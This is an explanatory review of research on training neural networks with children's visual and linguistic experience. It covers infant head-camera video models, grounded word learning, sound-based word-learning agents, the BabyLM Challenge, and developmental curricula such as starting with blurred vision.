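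The same team designed the physics test, which is new. It covers five kinds of event, such as pushing one object into another or removing an object's support. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame, so a rough prediction can pass. On a stricter scale from 0 (no change predicted) to 1 (a perfect match), the larger network scored 0.84. Its predictions of how supported objects move were the least accurate.

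V-JEPA 2 scored only 37 per cent on this test after training on the same child video, by a measure adapted to its design. It had still learned useful features, since a classifier trained on them with labels named ImageNet pictures correctly 53 per cent of the time, about what Long and colleagues got with DINOv2. The Zero-shot World Model has not closed the gap they found in recognising kinds of object. Its own tests concern motion, depth, outlines and contact.

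Variety still matters, especially for large networks. Increasing the network from 170 million to one billion parameters barely improved the outlines on child video, but raised the overlap from 0.522 to 0.610 on the varied video.

### Does the skill come from the training or from the readout?

A readout is a procedure for getting an answer out of a trained network, such as the nudging procedure. A simpler readout matches features, for example by finding the patch in the second frame whose internal representation is most like that of a given patch in the first. Aw and colleagues tried both readouts on the smaller network and on versions they trained with the same proportion of patches hidden in both frames.

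| Share of patches hidden (first frame, second frame) | Readout | Flow | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 90% (standard) | Nudging | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
| 0%, 90% (standard) | Matching | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| 90%, 90% | Nudging | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.479 |
| 90%, 90% | Matching | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.379 |
| 45%, 45% | Nudging | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.213 |
| 45%, 45% | Matching | 12.7% | 54.3% | 0.163 |

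Standard training combined with the nudging readout performs best on every task, so both the training and the readout contribute. Hiding patches in both frames disrupts the separation between appearance and motion, and performance on depth drops most. Performance on outlines hardly drops when 90 per cent of each frame is hidden.

The advantage over other methods is also small for outlines. DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, scored 0.484 with feature matching after training on the same child video. With four times as many pixels per picture, it scored 0.519, higher than either Zero-shot World Model trained on child video. These were its best scores from many settings tried on the test itself, which gives it some advantage.

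### One child's video, in order

Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from one child, about 13 days of waking life, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. On most tasks, the network did about as well as when it was trained on video from all the children.

They then trained a network on this child's video in a single pass, in order of age. Children also experience events in order, but training a network this way risks catastrophic forgetting. The researchers cut the video into ten-second clips and shuffled them only within periods of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. The daily shuffle loosely imitates replay during sleep. They report similar performance on all tasks, so training did not require shuffling the child's whole history.

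Other networks have done less well after a single pass. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) tested a network that links SAYCam pictures with words. After one pass, it chose the right two-word phrase for a picture 52.2 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. Ordinary training gave 63.1 per cent, and a method designed for continuous learning gave 61.0. Much of the gap between this network and the more successful ones may come from their different tasks. Almost any pair of frames contains some information about how things move, but a particular word may come up only a few times in months of recordings.

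### Which abilities came first?

Aw and colleagues tested the smaller network at nine points during training. For each ability, they measured the gain from the starting level (or from guessing) to the best score, and calculated how much training it took to reach half and 80 per cent of that gain.

| Ability | Training needed for half the gain | Training needed for 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3.3% | 4.6% |
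| Physics | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| Optical flow | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| Outlines | 12.6% | At least 69.8% |

The whole run corresponds to about 95 days of waking experience. On that scale, depth took about four days to reach 80 per cent, and outlines took at least 66 days.

The researchers warn that this order partly reflects the difficulty and scoring of the tests, and their figures support this. Physics comes before flow when the threshold is 80 per cent of the gain, but after it when the threshold is 50 per cent. Depth seems to come before flow even though the network calculates depth from flow. This is possible because a rough measure of flow is enough to tell which of two points is farther away, while the flow test requires locating a point to within a few pixels.

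Comparing this order with children's would require tests that suit both. Even without that comparison, the result shows that one network practising one task throughout can develop its abilities at different times. So if a child's abilities appear at different times, that alone doesn't show that separate brain regions matured on separate schedules.

### Comparison with the brain

The researchers next checked whether the network's features could predict brain activity, using scans of people looking at photographs and recordings from neurons in macaques. They fitted a linear formula from features to responses and tested it on pictures left out of the fitting. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as the noise in the recordings allows, though errors in estimating the noise can push scores above 1.

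In the higher visual areas, the smaller network scored 0.97 after training on child video. V-JEPA 2 scored 0.96 after the same training and 1.07 after its usual training on far more video. Switching to child video therefore lowered V-JEPA 2's score by about 10 per cent, but the Zero-shot World Model's by only about 2 per cent. This is evidence that the new design is better suited to a child's data, although the two were nearly equal as models of the brain after training on it.

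Early layers of the network best matched early visual areas, and deeper layers matched higher ones. All the networks compared had this pattern, so it doesn't favour the new design. The human scans came from adults, and infants' brains may represent the same pictures differently.

### What the network cannot do

The Zero-shot World Model does not represent word meanings. It may outline a cup without having a category for cups. Whether a model can also learn words from a child's video is a separate question.

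It also lacks object permanence, because its input is only two frames and it retains no information about a ball that rolled behind a sofa ten seconds ago. Aw and colleagues deliberately left out tests of object permanence, because a network could fail them through poor memory even if it modeled object motion correctly. So its high physics scores don't contradict V-JEPA's failures on tests with hidden objects.

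Its predictions also blur when the future is uncertain. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1). If the network predicts a value $p$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2$$

which is smallest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The best prediction under this rule is grey, a colour that will never occur. The researchers say they are building a version that handles several frames and predicts a range of possible outcomes. They want to use it to test whether the network expects heavy objects to be harder to move. The present version gave sensible predictions in 12 such scenes, but they did not score these numerically.

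The code and trained networks are public, but no other laboratory appears to have published a replication. In the closest later study, Xu and Cai found that as V-JEPA trained on BabyView, its surprise where the impossible event occurred grew stronger in the cases it got right, but its accuracy improved only modestly. Even two larger networks trained on big collections of ordinary video scored below 50 per cent on events where an object changed direction for no reason, so children's video can't be the only cause of that weakness.

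### Do the readouts smuggle in knowledge?

The Zero-shot World Model is trained without labels for objects such as cups, but its designers defined an object as whatever moves together when nudged, and wrote a program to find objects that way. This definition is close to what supporters of core knowledge think babies expect of objects from the start. The depth readout also relies on the designers' knowledge that nearby things shift more between the views from two eyes. In the physics test, people even marked the position of the hand.

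Aw and colleagues reply that any system needs some instruction about which task to do. Feature matching has built-in choices too, such as which layer to read and how similar two patches must be. They compare their readouts to a prompt that describes a task to a language model without giving examples. The masking experiments also support their argument. The same nudging program gave an overlap of 0.496 with the standard network and 0.213 with one of the badly trained ones, so the answers can't come from the program alone.

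The readouts do supply knowledge, though it is very general. The researchers largely accept this and call their position "architectural nativism", in which the network's design, its learning rule and the readouts are innate but the content comes from experience. The innate parts are short programs that could fit through the genomic bottleneck. The results count against theories that babies are born knowing many facts about objects, but much less against Spelke's more abstract version of core knowledge.

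It is also unclear whether a baby's brain does anything like this. It would have to make the same prediction with and without an imagined nudge, then compare the results. But babies do have the information that the network gets from the revealed corners, because their sense of balance and their own movement commands indicate whether the head is still.

Babies might instead learn the readouts. From four or five months, they can push a real object and watch which parts of the scene move with it. This gives them the comparison that the researchers had to program. Aw and colleagues suggest that a future network could learn to choose its own nudges, and that researchers could compare its choices with the head and hand movements recorded in BabyView.

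## Can a machine learn language from what one child hears?

To learn a word such as "cup", a child must find it in a continuous stream of sound, connect it with a kind of object and work out how it combines with other words. Researchers have mostly given machines these tasks separately. Some networks link transcribed speech to pictures, some learn from sound alone, and some learn only from text.

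### Linking words to pictures

The best-known attempt is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used 61 hours of SAYCam video from one boy, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It paired 37,500 transcribed utterances with about 600,000 video frames from the same moments. The network has two encoders. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, and had already been trained on the boy's video without any words. The other looks up a list for each word in an utterance and averages those lists. Training then uses a method called contrastive learning, which makes the lists for a frame and an utterance similar if they come from the same moment and dissimilar if they don't.

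For a batch of $N$ frames and their utterances, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, write the error as

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the list for frame $i$, $u_i$ is the list for its utterance, and $v_i\cdot u_i$ measures how similar they are. The constant $\tau$ sets how much differences in similarity count. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right utterance for the frame. Suppose a frame's similarity is 2 with its own utterance, and 1 and 0 with two others. With $\tau=1$, the fraction is 0.67 and the error is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 4, the error falls to 0.07. A corresponding term measures the error in picking the right frame for an utterance.

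A learner can't tell what a word means from a single scene. When a parent says "ball", a rug and a foot may also be in view. But over many scenes, balls appear with the word more often than rugs do, so linking "ball" to balls gives the lowest error. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures to choose from, much as psychologists test toddlers. One test used frames from the boy's own video and 22 common concepts. Another used 64 kinds of object photographed on a white background. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time on both.

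| Network | Boy's own video | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the boy's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained picture encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled frames from the video | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The shuffled network was trained on the same pictures and words, so the boy's network must have learned from their timing. In 2024, the most striking result was how close the boy's network came to CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on thousands of times more data. CLIP did much better on the new pictures, recognising nearly all of them, while the boy's network scored above 50 per cent on only 16 of the 64 words. It had learned to recognise words mainly in the settings it was trained on.

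Vong and colleagues also estimated that the network needed at least seven natural examples from ordinary talk to learn as much as it would from one labelled picture. It did best on things that look much the same each time, such as cars and cribs, and had trouble with hands and toys.

*A camera wearing baby taught an AI to learn words*, a repost of *Scientific American*'s coverage, reports two psychologists' reactions. Sullivan had believed that learning a word's meaning required specific built-in machinery, but the study convinced her that it was possible without such machinery "in at least one case". Smith called the study an elegant demonstration but pointed out that it isn't sufficient evidence of what happens in a child.

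Vong and Lake later extended the work to all three SAYCam children, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. The software was poor at telling speakers apart, so the researchers kept all the speech, including the child's own. They trained separate networks on each child's data, and these also learned to link words with pictures. Changing the networks' design made only a modest difference.

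### How often do people talk about what a baby can see?

Contrastive learning depends on people talking about things in view, and they often don't. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded during it, in BabyView video from 19 children. On average, only 12.64 per cent of what adults said closely matched the child's view, with some families near 8 per cent and others near 16. When speech didn't match, one parent was talking about the cows the child would see in Ohio, and another was offering a fork when none was visible. Some of the closest matches came from picture books, because the frame contained the words the parent was reading aloud.

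CLIP may have missed some matches, since people could often pair utterances with frames that it scored low. Still, a child's experience is very different from a collection of captioned photographs, and the EgoBabyVLM study measured the difference. Lin and colleagues calculated the similarity between each utterance $c_i$ and its own frame $v_i$, and then between each utterance and a frame chosen at random. This gives two distributions of similarity scores, $P$ for the real pairs and $Q$ for the random ones. The match between speech and scene is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

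$$A = \text{JSD}(P \parallel Q)$$

$A$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is the number of bits of information that a similarity score provides about whether a pair is real or random. BabyView scored 0.012 and captioned images scored 0.916. A different scoring network, designed to handle video as well, gave 0.059 and 0.969.

The team trained two kinds of network on each of four collections, kept to roughly the same size. CLIP+ is a contrastive network that is also trained on pictures and text separately. LLaVA learns to produce the words that go with a picture. The tests consist of about 3,700 choices between two options, covering nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, such as those showing who does what to whom. All the words in a network's tests appear in its own training data.

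| Training data | Match between speech and scene | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned images | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the networks trained on child video learned almost nothing that these tests could detect. Versions of CLIP and LLaVA trained on web data scored 78.8 and 93.4 per cent.

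Lin and colleagues conclude that the weak match causes the failure, and they tested this by giving some of the images the wrong captions. With a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the captions shuffled, CLIP+ scored 65.9, 64.6, 61.2 and 48.8 per cent. The match clearly matters, but even with only one caption in four correct, the network still did better than the one trained on instructional videos. If about one utterance in eight fits the scene, as Tan's figures suggest, the score should fall between 61.2 and 48.8 per cent, as the result for child video does. But the captions also average ten words, against five for the utterances around children, and the web images are more varied, so the weak match may not be the only cause.

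Learning from pictures didn't improve the networks' language either. The text encoder in CLIP+ averaged 72.4 per cent on tests of grammar and meaning after training on the BabyView transcripts alone, and 71.4 per cent after training with the video as well.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Vong's network seemed to succeed on one child's video, while Lin's failed on video from about thirty. Much of the difference comes from the tests. Since guessing gives 25 per cent on one and 50 per cent on the other, a fair comparison uses the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score:

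$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing}}{100 - \text{guessing}}$$

By this measure, Vong's network covered 49 per cent of the distance on frames from the boy's own video, but only 13 per cent on new pictures. CLIP+ covered 7 per cent on the nouns and adjectives in Lin's test, which also uses new pictures. These are AI-generated, some are cartoons, and some of the words are rare. The two studies' results are therefore roughly consistent on how well such networks apply words to things they haven't seen.

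The remaining gap could have several causes. The boy's network was trained on video from one home, with the same crib and cat, while Lin's had to learn from many homes at once. Automatic transcription is an unlikely cause, because Vong and Lake used it too. Lin and colleagues also point out that their networks match each utterance with video frames from the same moment, although a parent may name a toy a few seconds before or after it comes into view. A network with a longer memory might find better matches in the same video.

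Tracking which words and sights occur together seems to be enough for a machine to start learning common words in familiar surroundings. But no machine has yet learned a vocabulary close to a toddler's this way. By 18 to 24 months, a toddler understands about 300 words and can apply many of them to new objects.

Meta's *Leaderboard* for Lin and colleagues' contest lists entries alongside the official baselines and models trained on web data. The organisers will consider the contest a success if networks trained only on BabyView close a meaningful part of the gap to the web-trained models without getting worse at vision or language separately.

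### Learning words from sound

All these networks receive speech as written words, with the spaces already in place. Babies don't. The learning agent that Raviv and colleagues described in a March 2026 preprint, and published in *Science* that autumn, starts from sound. The team trained eight agents, each on the speech around one child in the Princeton home recordings. An agent begins with random connections and has no information about phonemes (the basic sounds that distinguish words), word boundaries or vocabulary. It has three parts:

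1. **The encoder** divides sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and gives each slice one of 512 labels. It learns by hiding most of the input and predicting the labels of the hidden slices from what is left.
2. **The decoder** predicts the next label from the ones before it.
3. **The dictionary** stores sequences that the decoder predicts reliably. They can be parts of words, whole words or short phrases.

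A learner can find words by predicting the next sound, because sounds are easier to predict inside a word than across its edges. After "bana-", the next sound is almost certain to be "n", but after "banana" it could be nearly anything.

The agent hears speech in its original order, one day at a time. The daily amount rises from two hours in the early months to eight hours at 14 months, as babies stay awake longer. Each day ends with a sleep-like replay of earlier speech. The decoder learns very slowly at first and speeds up later, when the encoder's labels are stable. Training an agent on 30 months of experience took about 42 hours on a single chip.

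Each week, the researchers tested the agent on speech from the following week. They counted a word as learned once the agent had predicted it confidently through at least 90 per cent of its length on at least 15 occasions. For the children, they used checklists that parents filled in each month to show which words their child understood.

The agent for a child called Coral had labels that reliably picked out 38 of the 39 English phonemes by about 15 months. The exception was the rare sound in the middle of "measure". On the 649 words taken from the checklist, the agent's progress closely followed Coral's. She understood 97 at 12 months and an estimated 632 at 24 months. Across all eight children, child and agent reached the same share of the vocabulary an average of 22 days apart.

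Part of this agreement is with estimated data, because parents stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months and the researchers extended the curves from there. For three children, they also extended the agent's curve because there were too few recordings. The two curves also measure different abilities, since the agent learns to predict what a word sounds like, while the parents reported whether their child understood it. The agent can't connect "cup" with cups, so it has solved a different part of the problem from Vong's network. Babies recognise the sound of some words months before they seem to know the meanings.

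### Less speech, less replay

The researchers also trained Coral's agent on only part of each day's speech. With 10 per cent of the speech, it had learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30 per cent it had learned 80, and with 70 per cent it had learned about nine-tenths as many as with all the speech. The agent needed more speech to learn rarer words. With half the speech, its total vocabulary, including words not on the checklist, was only about 19 per cent as large as with all of it.

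Raviv and colleagues interpret this as evidence that early language learning depends on rich input. But comparison with real children suggests that the agent learns inefficiently. Coral's home provided about 10 million words a year, or 27,000 a day. Half of that is slightly more than the Denver average of 13,000. Thirty per cent is about 8,000 words a day, and some families in day-long recordings speak fewer than half that many around their children. Children in these families may have smaller vocabularies, but they understand more than a few dozen words by their second birthday.

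Replay had a large effect too. When the agent heard each day's speech once, with no replay, it barely learned any words, and five exposures helped little. It needed about 25 to 30 exposures, after which more replay made almost no difference. If this is meant literally as a model of sleep, the brain would have to replay speech very fast. Eight hours of speech replayed 24 times comes to 192 hours, so a toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay it all night at 16 times its original speed. Rats' brains do replay runs through a maze much faster than the rat ran them, but only in short bursts. The model's replay is better understood as a stand-in for whatever lets a brain learn more than a network does from hearing something once.

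Both experiments also call for caution because the schedule that speeds up the decoder's learning depends on the number of training steps. An agent with less speech or less replay takes fewer steps, so unless the schedule is adjusted, its decoder could still be learning slowly at 24 months. Some of the failure might then come from the schedule rather than from a lack of experience.

### How much of the match did the researchers build in?

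The researchers set three features of each agent using the vocabulary of the child it was meant to match. They chose how often the agent updates its connections so that the encoder would be stable at about the age when the child understood 50 words. They timed the decoder to speed up at the age when the child knew half the words on the checklist. For the amount of replay, they chose whichever of 25, 30, 35 or 40 exposures best fit the child's progress.

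The eight children reached half the checklist at ages from about 12 to 22 months, and their agents did so at similar ages. But the researchers had used those ages to set the agents' timing, so the match is weak evidence that the children learned at different speeds because of what they heard. The agents were less accurate in reproducing how steeply each child's vocabulary grew, which the settings controlled less directly.

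Other results don't depend on this fitting. The same design learned between 36 and 38 phonemes in every home, at 12 to 15 months. Raviv and colleagues also report strong agreement in the order nouns were learned, though a tendency to learn frequent words first might produce much of that. A harder test would be to train an agent on one child's recordings with another child's settings, and see which child's vocabulary it resembled.

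The agents learned from synthetic speech rather than the original recordings. Household sound is full of echoes, clattering and overlapping voices, so the team transcribed the speech and had a text-to-speech program read it out. Each home's version used eight women's voices, including one matched to the mother's that read 30 per cent of the material. This kept the words in order but removed the noise, the other speakers and the tone in which people had said things. Parents often stretch and stress important words when talking to babies, so some of what the program removed might have helped. But its clear and consistent pronunciation probably made phonemes much easier to find. Because the program had learned from large amounts of human speech, the agents also had indirect help that no baby gets. The results show that the words in one home, spoken clearly, are enough for this kind of learning,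 but not yet that a machine can do it from the sound that reaches a baby's ears.

### Learning from text alone

Networks do much better with little data when they learn only from text. In 2021 Philip Huebner and his colleagues trained BabyBERTa, a small language model, on about five million words of speech to children. On a grammar test that used only words common in such speech, it did about as well as a standard model trained on roughly 6,000 times as many words. Vong and Lake cite studies in which networks learned some grammar and word meaning from the transcripts of a single child.

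The BabyLM Challenge has tested this approach on a larger scale since 2023. Its main track has a limit of 100 million words, and a smaller track has a limit of 10 million. At the Denver average, a child hears about 10 million words by age two and about 50 million by age ten. Neither track's text represents one child's input. In the 2024 edition, transcripts of conversations with children made up a little under a third of the 100 million words, and the rest included books, film subtitles and a simplified encyclopedia.

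Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs in the garden are asleep" and "The dogs in the garden is asleep". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability:

$$P(\text{correct sentence}) > P(\text{incorrect sentence})$$

Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, of the University of Oslo, won the main text tracks in the first two years by changing the network's design and the task it was trained on. In an ordinary language model, each layer passes its output only to the next. In their 2023 entry, each layer received a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, with the weights learned during training. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the contest, reported that the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

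The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trained on the same sentences in two ways. Sometimes it predicted the next word from the words before it, and sometimes it filled in hidden words using the text on both sides. The organisers also found that entries using more computation tended to score higher. This fits the earlier estimate that children process each word more intensively than language models do, but it also meant that an entry could raise its score by training on the same text repeatedly.

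*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. For the third round, the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text and allowed entrants to have a small model learn from a larger one's feedback. New architectures and training tasks again tended to do best, though feedback from a larger model could produce good results too. But because the larger model has far more than a child's experience, a small model that learns from it no longer shows what a model can learn from 100 million words alone.

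### Why did curricula fail?

Curricula were among the most popular ideas in the first contest. Entrants sorted the text from short sentences to long ones, from common words to rare ones, or from child-directed speech to encyclopedia articles. Most found little or no benefit over random order, although a few reported small gains.

Richard Diehl Martinez and his colleagues at Cambridge ran one of the more thorough tests, with three kinds of curriculum. One limited the network's vocabulary early in training. Another changed the order of the text, based either on what infants are thought to hear first or on how difficult the text was for the network. A third trained the network to predict a word's class, such as noun or verb, before the harder task of predicting the word itself. None consistently improved on the team's own network trained without a curriculum. A better design and better training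 settings helped much more.

This result is weaker evidence against theories of child development than it may seem. This kind of curriculum only reorders a fixed collection of text, and the network usually goes through the collection several times, which weakens any effect of the order. Sentence length is also a crude guide to what a learner is ready for. "What's that?" is short, but a network without visual input can't learn much from it. The experiments do show that putting simple text first is not enough to explain why children need so few words.

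### Which abilities do the tests leave out?

A good BabyLM score mostly reflects grammar, general knowledge and the ability to adapt to new text tasks. For some of those tasks, engineers train the model further on thousands of labelled examples, which children don't get. In 2025 the organisers added tests of how closely models resemble people. One tests how a model changes the form of invented words, a task psychologists have given children since the 1950s. Another tests whether people read more slowly at words the model rates as unlikely.

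The text tracks still leave out most of what Raviv's agents and Vong's network were built to do. The model doesn't have to find words in sound or pick out a cup when it reads "cup". The contest has had a separate track for text with images, but in 2024 no entry beat the organisers' baselines. The tests also cover little of conversation. A two-year-old who says "more" while holding out an empty cup has to choose a word, get someone's attention and notice whether the request worked, but a model can win without doing any of these.

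## Does it matter in what order and at what age experience comes?

Sorting text from simple to complex rarely helped the BabyLM models. But children's abilities also change with age, since young children remember less than older learners and newborns see poorly. Some researchers think these limits help them learn. Age itself also seems to matter, because people who start learning a language late usually learn it less well, no matter how long they use it.

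### Can a poor memory help?

The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed the "less is more" hypothesis in 1990 to explain why children end up better at languages than adults, even though adults do better on most other learning tasks. She and Jacqueline Johnson had asked 46 native speakers of Chinese or Korean, who had moved to the United States between the ages of 3 and 39, to judge whether 276 English sentences were grammatical. Those who arrived by age seven averaged 269 correct answers, the same as native English speakers. Those who arrived after sixteen averaged 210; guessing would give 138.

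Newport also studied deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who were first exposed to it after age twelve had little trouble with basic word order, but made more mistakes with the parts that make up a sign. They often used a whole sign as a fixed unit where a native signer would have changed one part.

Her explanation was that children remember only pieces of what they hear or see. Suppose a word has three parts and the scene it describes has three relevant features. A learner who remembers everything has seven possible sets of parts (three single parts, three pairs and the whole word) and seven possible sets of features, which makes 49 ways to match them. A child who remembers one part and one feature has only one match to consider. That match will often be wrong, but over many occasions the correct matches will recur more often than the others.

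Elman's network learned grammar only when it started with a limited memory or simple sentences, which seemed to show the same benefit in a machine. But Rohde and Plaut's networks learned well from full sentences, and they found two main reasons for the different results. One was that Elman had set the starting connection strengths very close to zero, so the network's early output hardly depended on its input and its errors produced only tiny corrections. With larger starting strengths, a network could learn the complex language from the beginning.

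The result also depended on the artificial language. In English, a listener who hears "the dogs that the boy feeds" has some idea which verbs might follow, because dogs are more likely than boys to bark. Elman's language had few such restrictions on which nouns and verbs go together. When Rohde and Plaut added more, starting with simple sentences became more of a disadvantage. They argued that these networks start small anyway, because they learn links between neighbouring words before links between distant ones. If so, a designer gains little by imposing a further limit.

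Newport's idea could still be right about people. In 2001 Alan Kersten and Julie Earles taught adults a small artificial language, and those who first heard short pieces of it learned it better than those who heard whole sentences throughout. Adults can benefit from simpler input, though children may succeed for reasons unrelated to their memory.

### Starting with blurred vision

A newborn's eyesight is about 20/600, so the finest detail it can see is thirty times coarser than what an adult with normal vision can see. At three months, babies are also about fifty times less sensitive to contrast than adults, according to *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023). Visual sharpness approaches the adult level between 6 and 12 months but keeps improving until about age three.

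In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and his colleagues argued that starting life with blurred vision is useful. Part of their evidence came from children born with cataracts that surgeons removed only later. The eye keeps maturing behind a clouded lens, so these children begin seeing with sharper vision than a newborn's. Years afterwards, many can tell faces apart by the shape of an eye or mouth but have trouble when only the spacing between features differs. Vogelsang's team suggested that sharp vision had let the children rely on small details, whereas a blurred face can be recognised only by its overall arrangement.

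The team then trained networks to recognise faces. One group saw only sharp pictures, another saw only blurred ones, a third switched from blurred to sharp halfway through, and a fourth switched from sharp to blurred. The networks that went from blurred to sharp recognised faces best across a wide range of blur. Their first layer also responded to larger areas of the picture, and still did after the pictures became sharp.

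The cataract evidence has a different weakness. These children missed months or years of normal sight, and that loss alone could explain their difficulties, even if starting with sharp vision did no harm. Similar evidence about colour has the same weakness. Children who gained sight late had unusual trouble recognising pictures without colour, and networks trained first on grey pictures coped better with such pictures than networks trained on colour throughout.

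Early blur may also affect how a visual system divides its work. MIT's *Study* describes networks that saw coarse grey pictures in the first half of training and sharp colour ones in the second. The networks developed one set of units that responded to coarse, colourless patterns and another that responded more to fine detail or colour. Two visual pathways in the brain are divided in a roughly similar way.

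In 2019, Gal Katzhendler and Daphna Weinshall disputed the benefit of blur. They reported that starting with blurred pictures could lower a network's final accuracy, because the network settled on a poor solution that later training on sharp pictures did not correct. Vogelsang's team replied, but much of the disagreement depends on the network's task. Early practice with blur obviously helps a network recognise blurred faces, but it is less clear why it should help with sharp pictures.

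Later work gave mixed answers. In one experiment that Jinsi and colleagues review, networks trained first on blurred pictures recognised such pictures better only if training continued to include some, and they represented sharp pictures no differently from other networks. Jinsi and colleagues trained networks on more than 500 kinds of object, reducing the blur over the first 50 passes through the pictures. This improved accuracy, including on finer distinctions between categories, but only when all the pictures were grey. Babies see colour poorly at first, but by four to six months they tell hues apart much as adults do, while their vision is still fairly blurred.

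### Visual diets from birth to adulthood

Researchers have since imitated other features of infant vision besides blur. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements into a schedule of how sharpness, colour and contrast change in human vision from birth to age 25. They then filtered a network's training pictures to match its simulated age, which in one version rose by two months with each pass through the data.

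The contrast filter treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, and deletes the weak ones. At age $t$ in months, it removes every pattern whose power is below

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. If $\beta$ is 0.0001 and sensitivity at birth is 0, the filter removes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. The threshold falls to zero as sensitivity reaches the adult level.

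The main test used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, out of all answers that follow either the shape or the surface. Adults score about 0.96. After ordinary training on 1.5 million pictures, a network scored 0.34 and named 63.0 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. One version of the diet raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. Stronger versions reached 0.83 and 0.90, but the one that reached 0.83 lowered accuracy by about four points.

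Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the filters:

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Contrast mattered far more than blur, the main focus of earlier research. Strong coarse patterns tend to carry an object's outline, while weak ones mostly carry texture, so removing the weak ones leaves the network with little but shape to use.

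The order of the pictures also had an effect. When the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, the network saw the same mixture of filtered pictures but chose by shape less often. However, they had picked their versions of the diet after trying many settings, and they warn that the diet isn't an exact copy of what babies see.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures without labels. For the first 30 per cent of training, the pictures went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. The remaining 70 per cent used ordinary methods. Throughout, the network learned to represent neighbouring video frames similarly, since they usually show the same things.

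The team trained four types of network on about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child. The table shows the networks' average results. For corrupted pictures, such as noisy or foggy ones, it gives the error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Test | Infant diet | Diet with stages shuffled | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the child's video | 58.1% | 50.6% | 52.7% |
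| The same, corrupted (error) | 78.1 | 88.3 | 86.0 |
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | 70.1% | 65.7% | 70.3% |
| The same, corrupted (error) | 68.3 | 80.1 | 74.0 |
| Which of two things is closer | 71.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |

The diet helped most with corrupted pictures and made no difference, on average, to clear photographs. Ordinary training also lacked the step that matches neighbouring frames, so some of the diet's advantage may come from that step rather than from infant-like vision. In a separate test with videos of 50 kinds of object, one of the four networks named 80.1 per cent of clear pictures correctly after the diet and 85.0 per cent after ordinary training.

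Cai and colleagues go too far when they take their networks' gradual improvement at judging depth as a sign that depth perception isn't innate in humans. The networks began with random connections, so they had to learn depth perception whether or not humans are born with it.

### A baby's video in its natural order

What a baby looks at also changes as it learns to sit, crawl and walk. In *Infant egocentric scene statistics*, McAdams, Colwell and colleagues (2026) found that infants' views are simpler than adults'. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network benefits from training on the simplest views first. They used about 40 hours of head-camera video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4, 6 to 8, and 10 to 12 months.

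The main network learned by filling in hidden parts of short video clips. It trained for 5,000 steps on each age group, with one version going from youngest to oldest and another from oldest to youngest. Another network trained for just as long on a random mixture of ages. The researchers tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's features to recognise actions and the movements of toys. Training from youngest to oldest gave the best results on all three tests and the reverse order gave the worst, although both versions had seen the same video.

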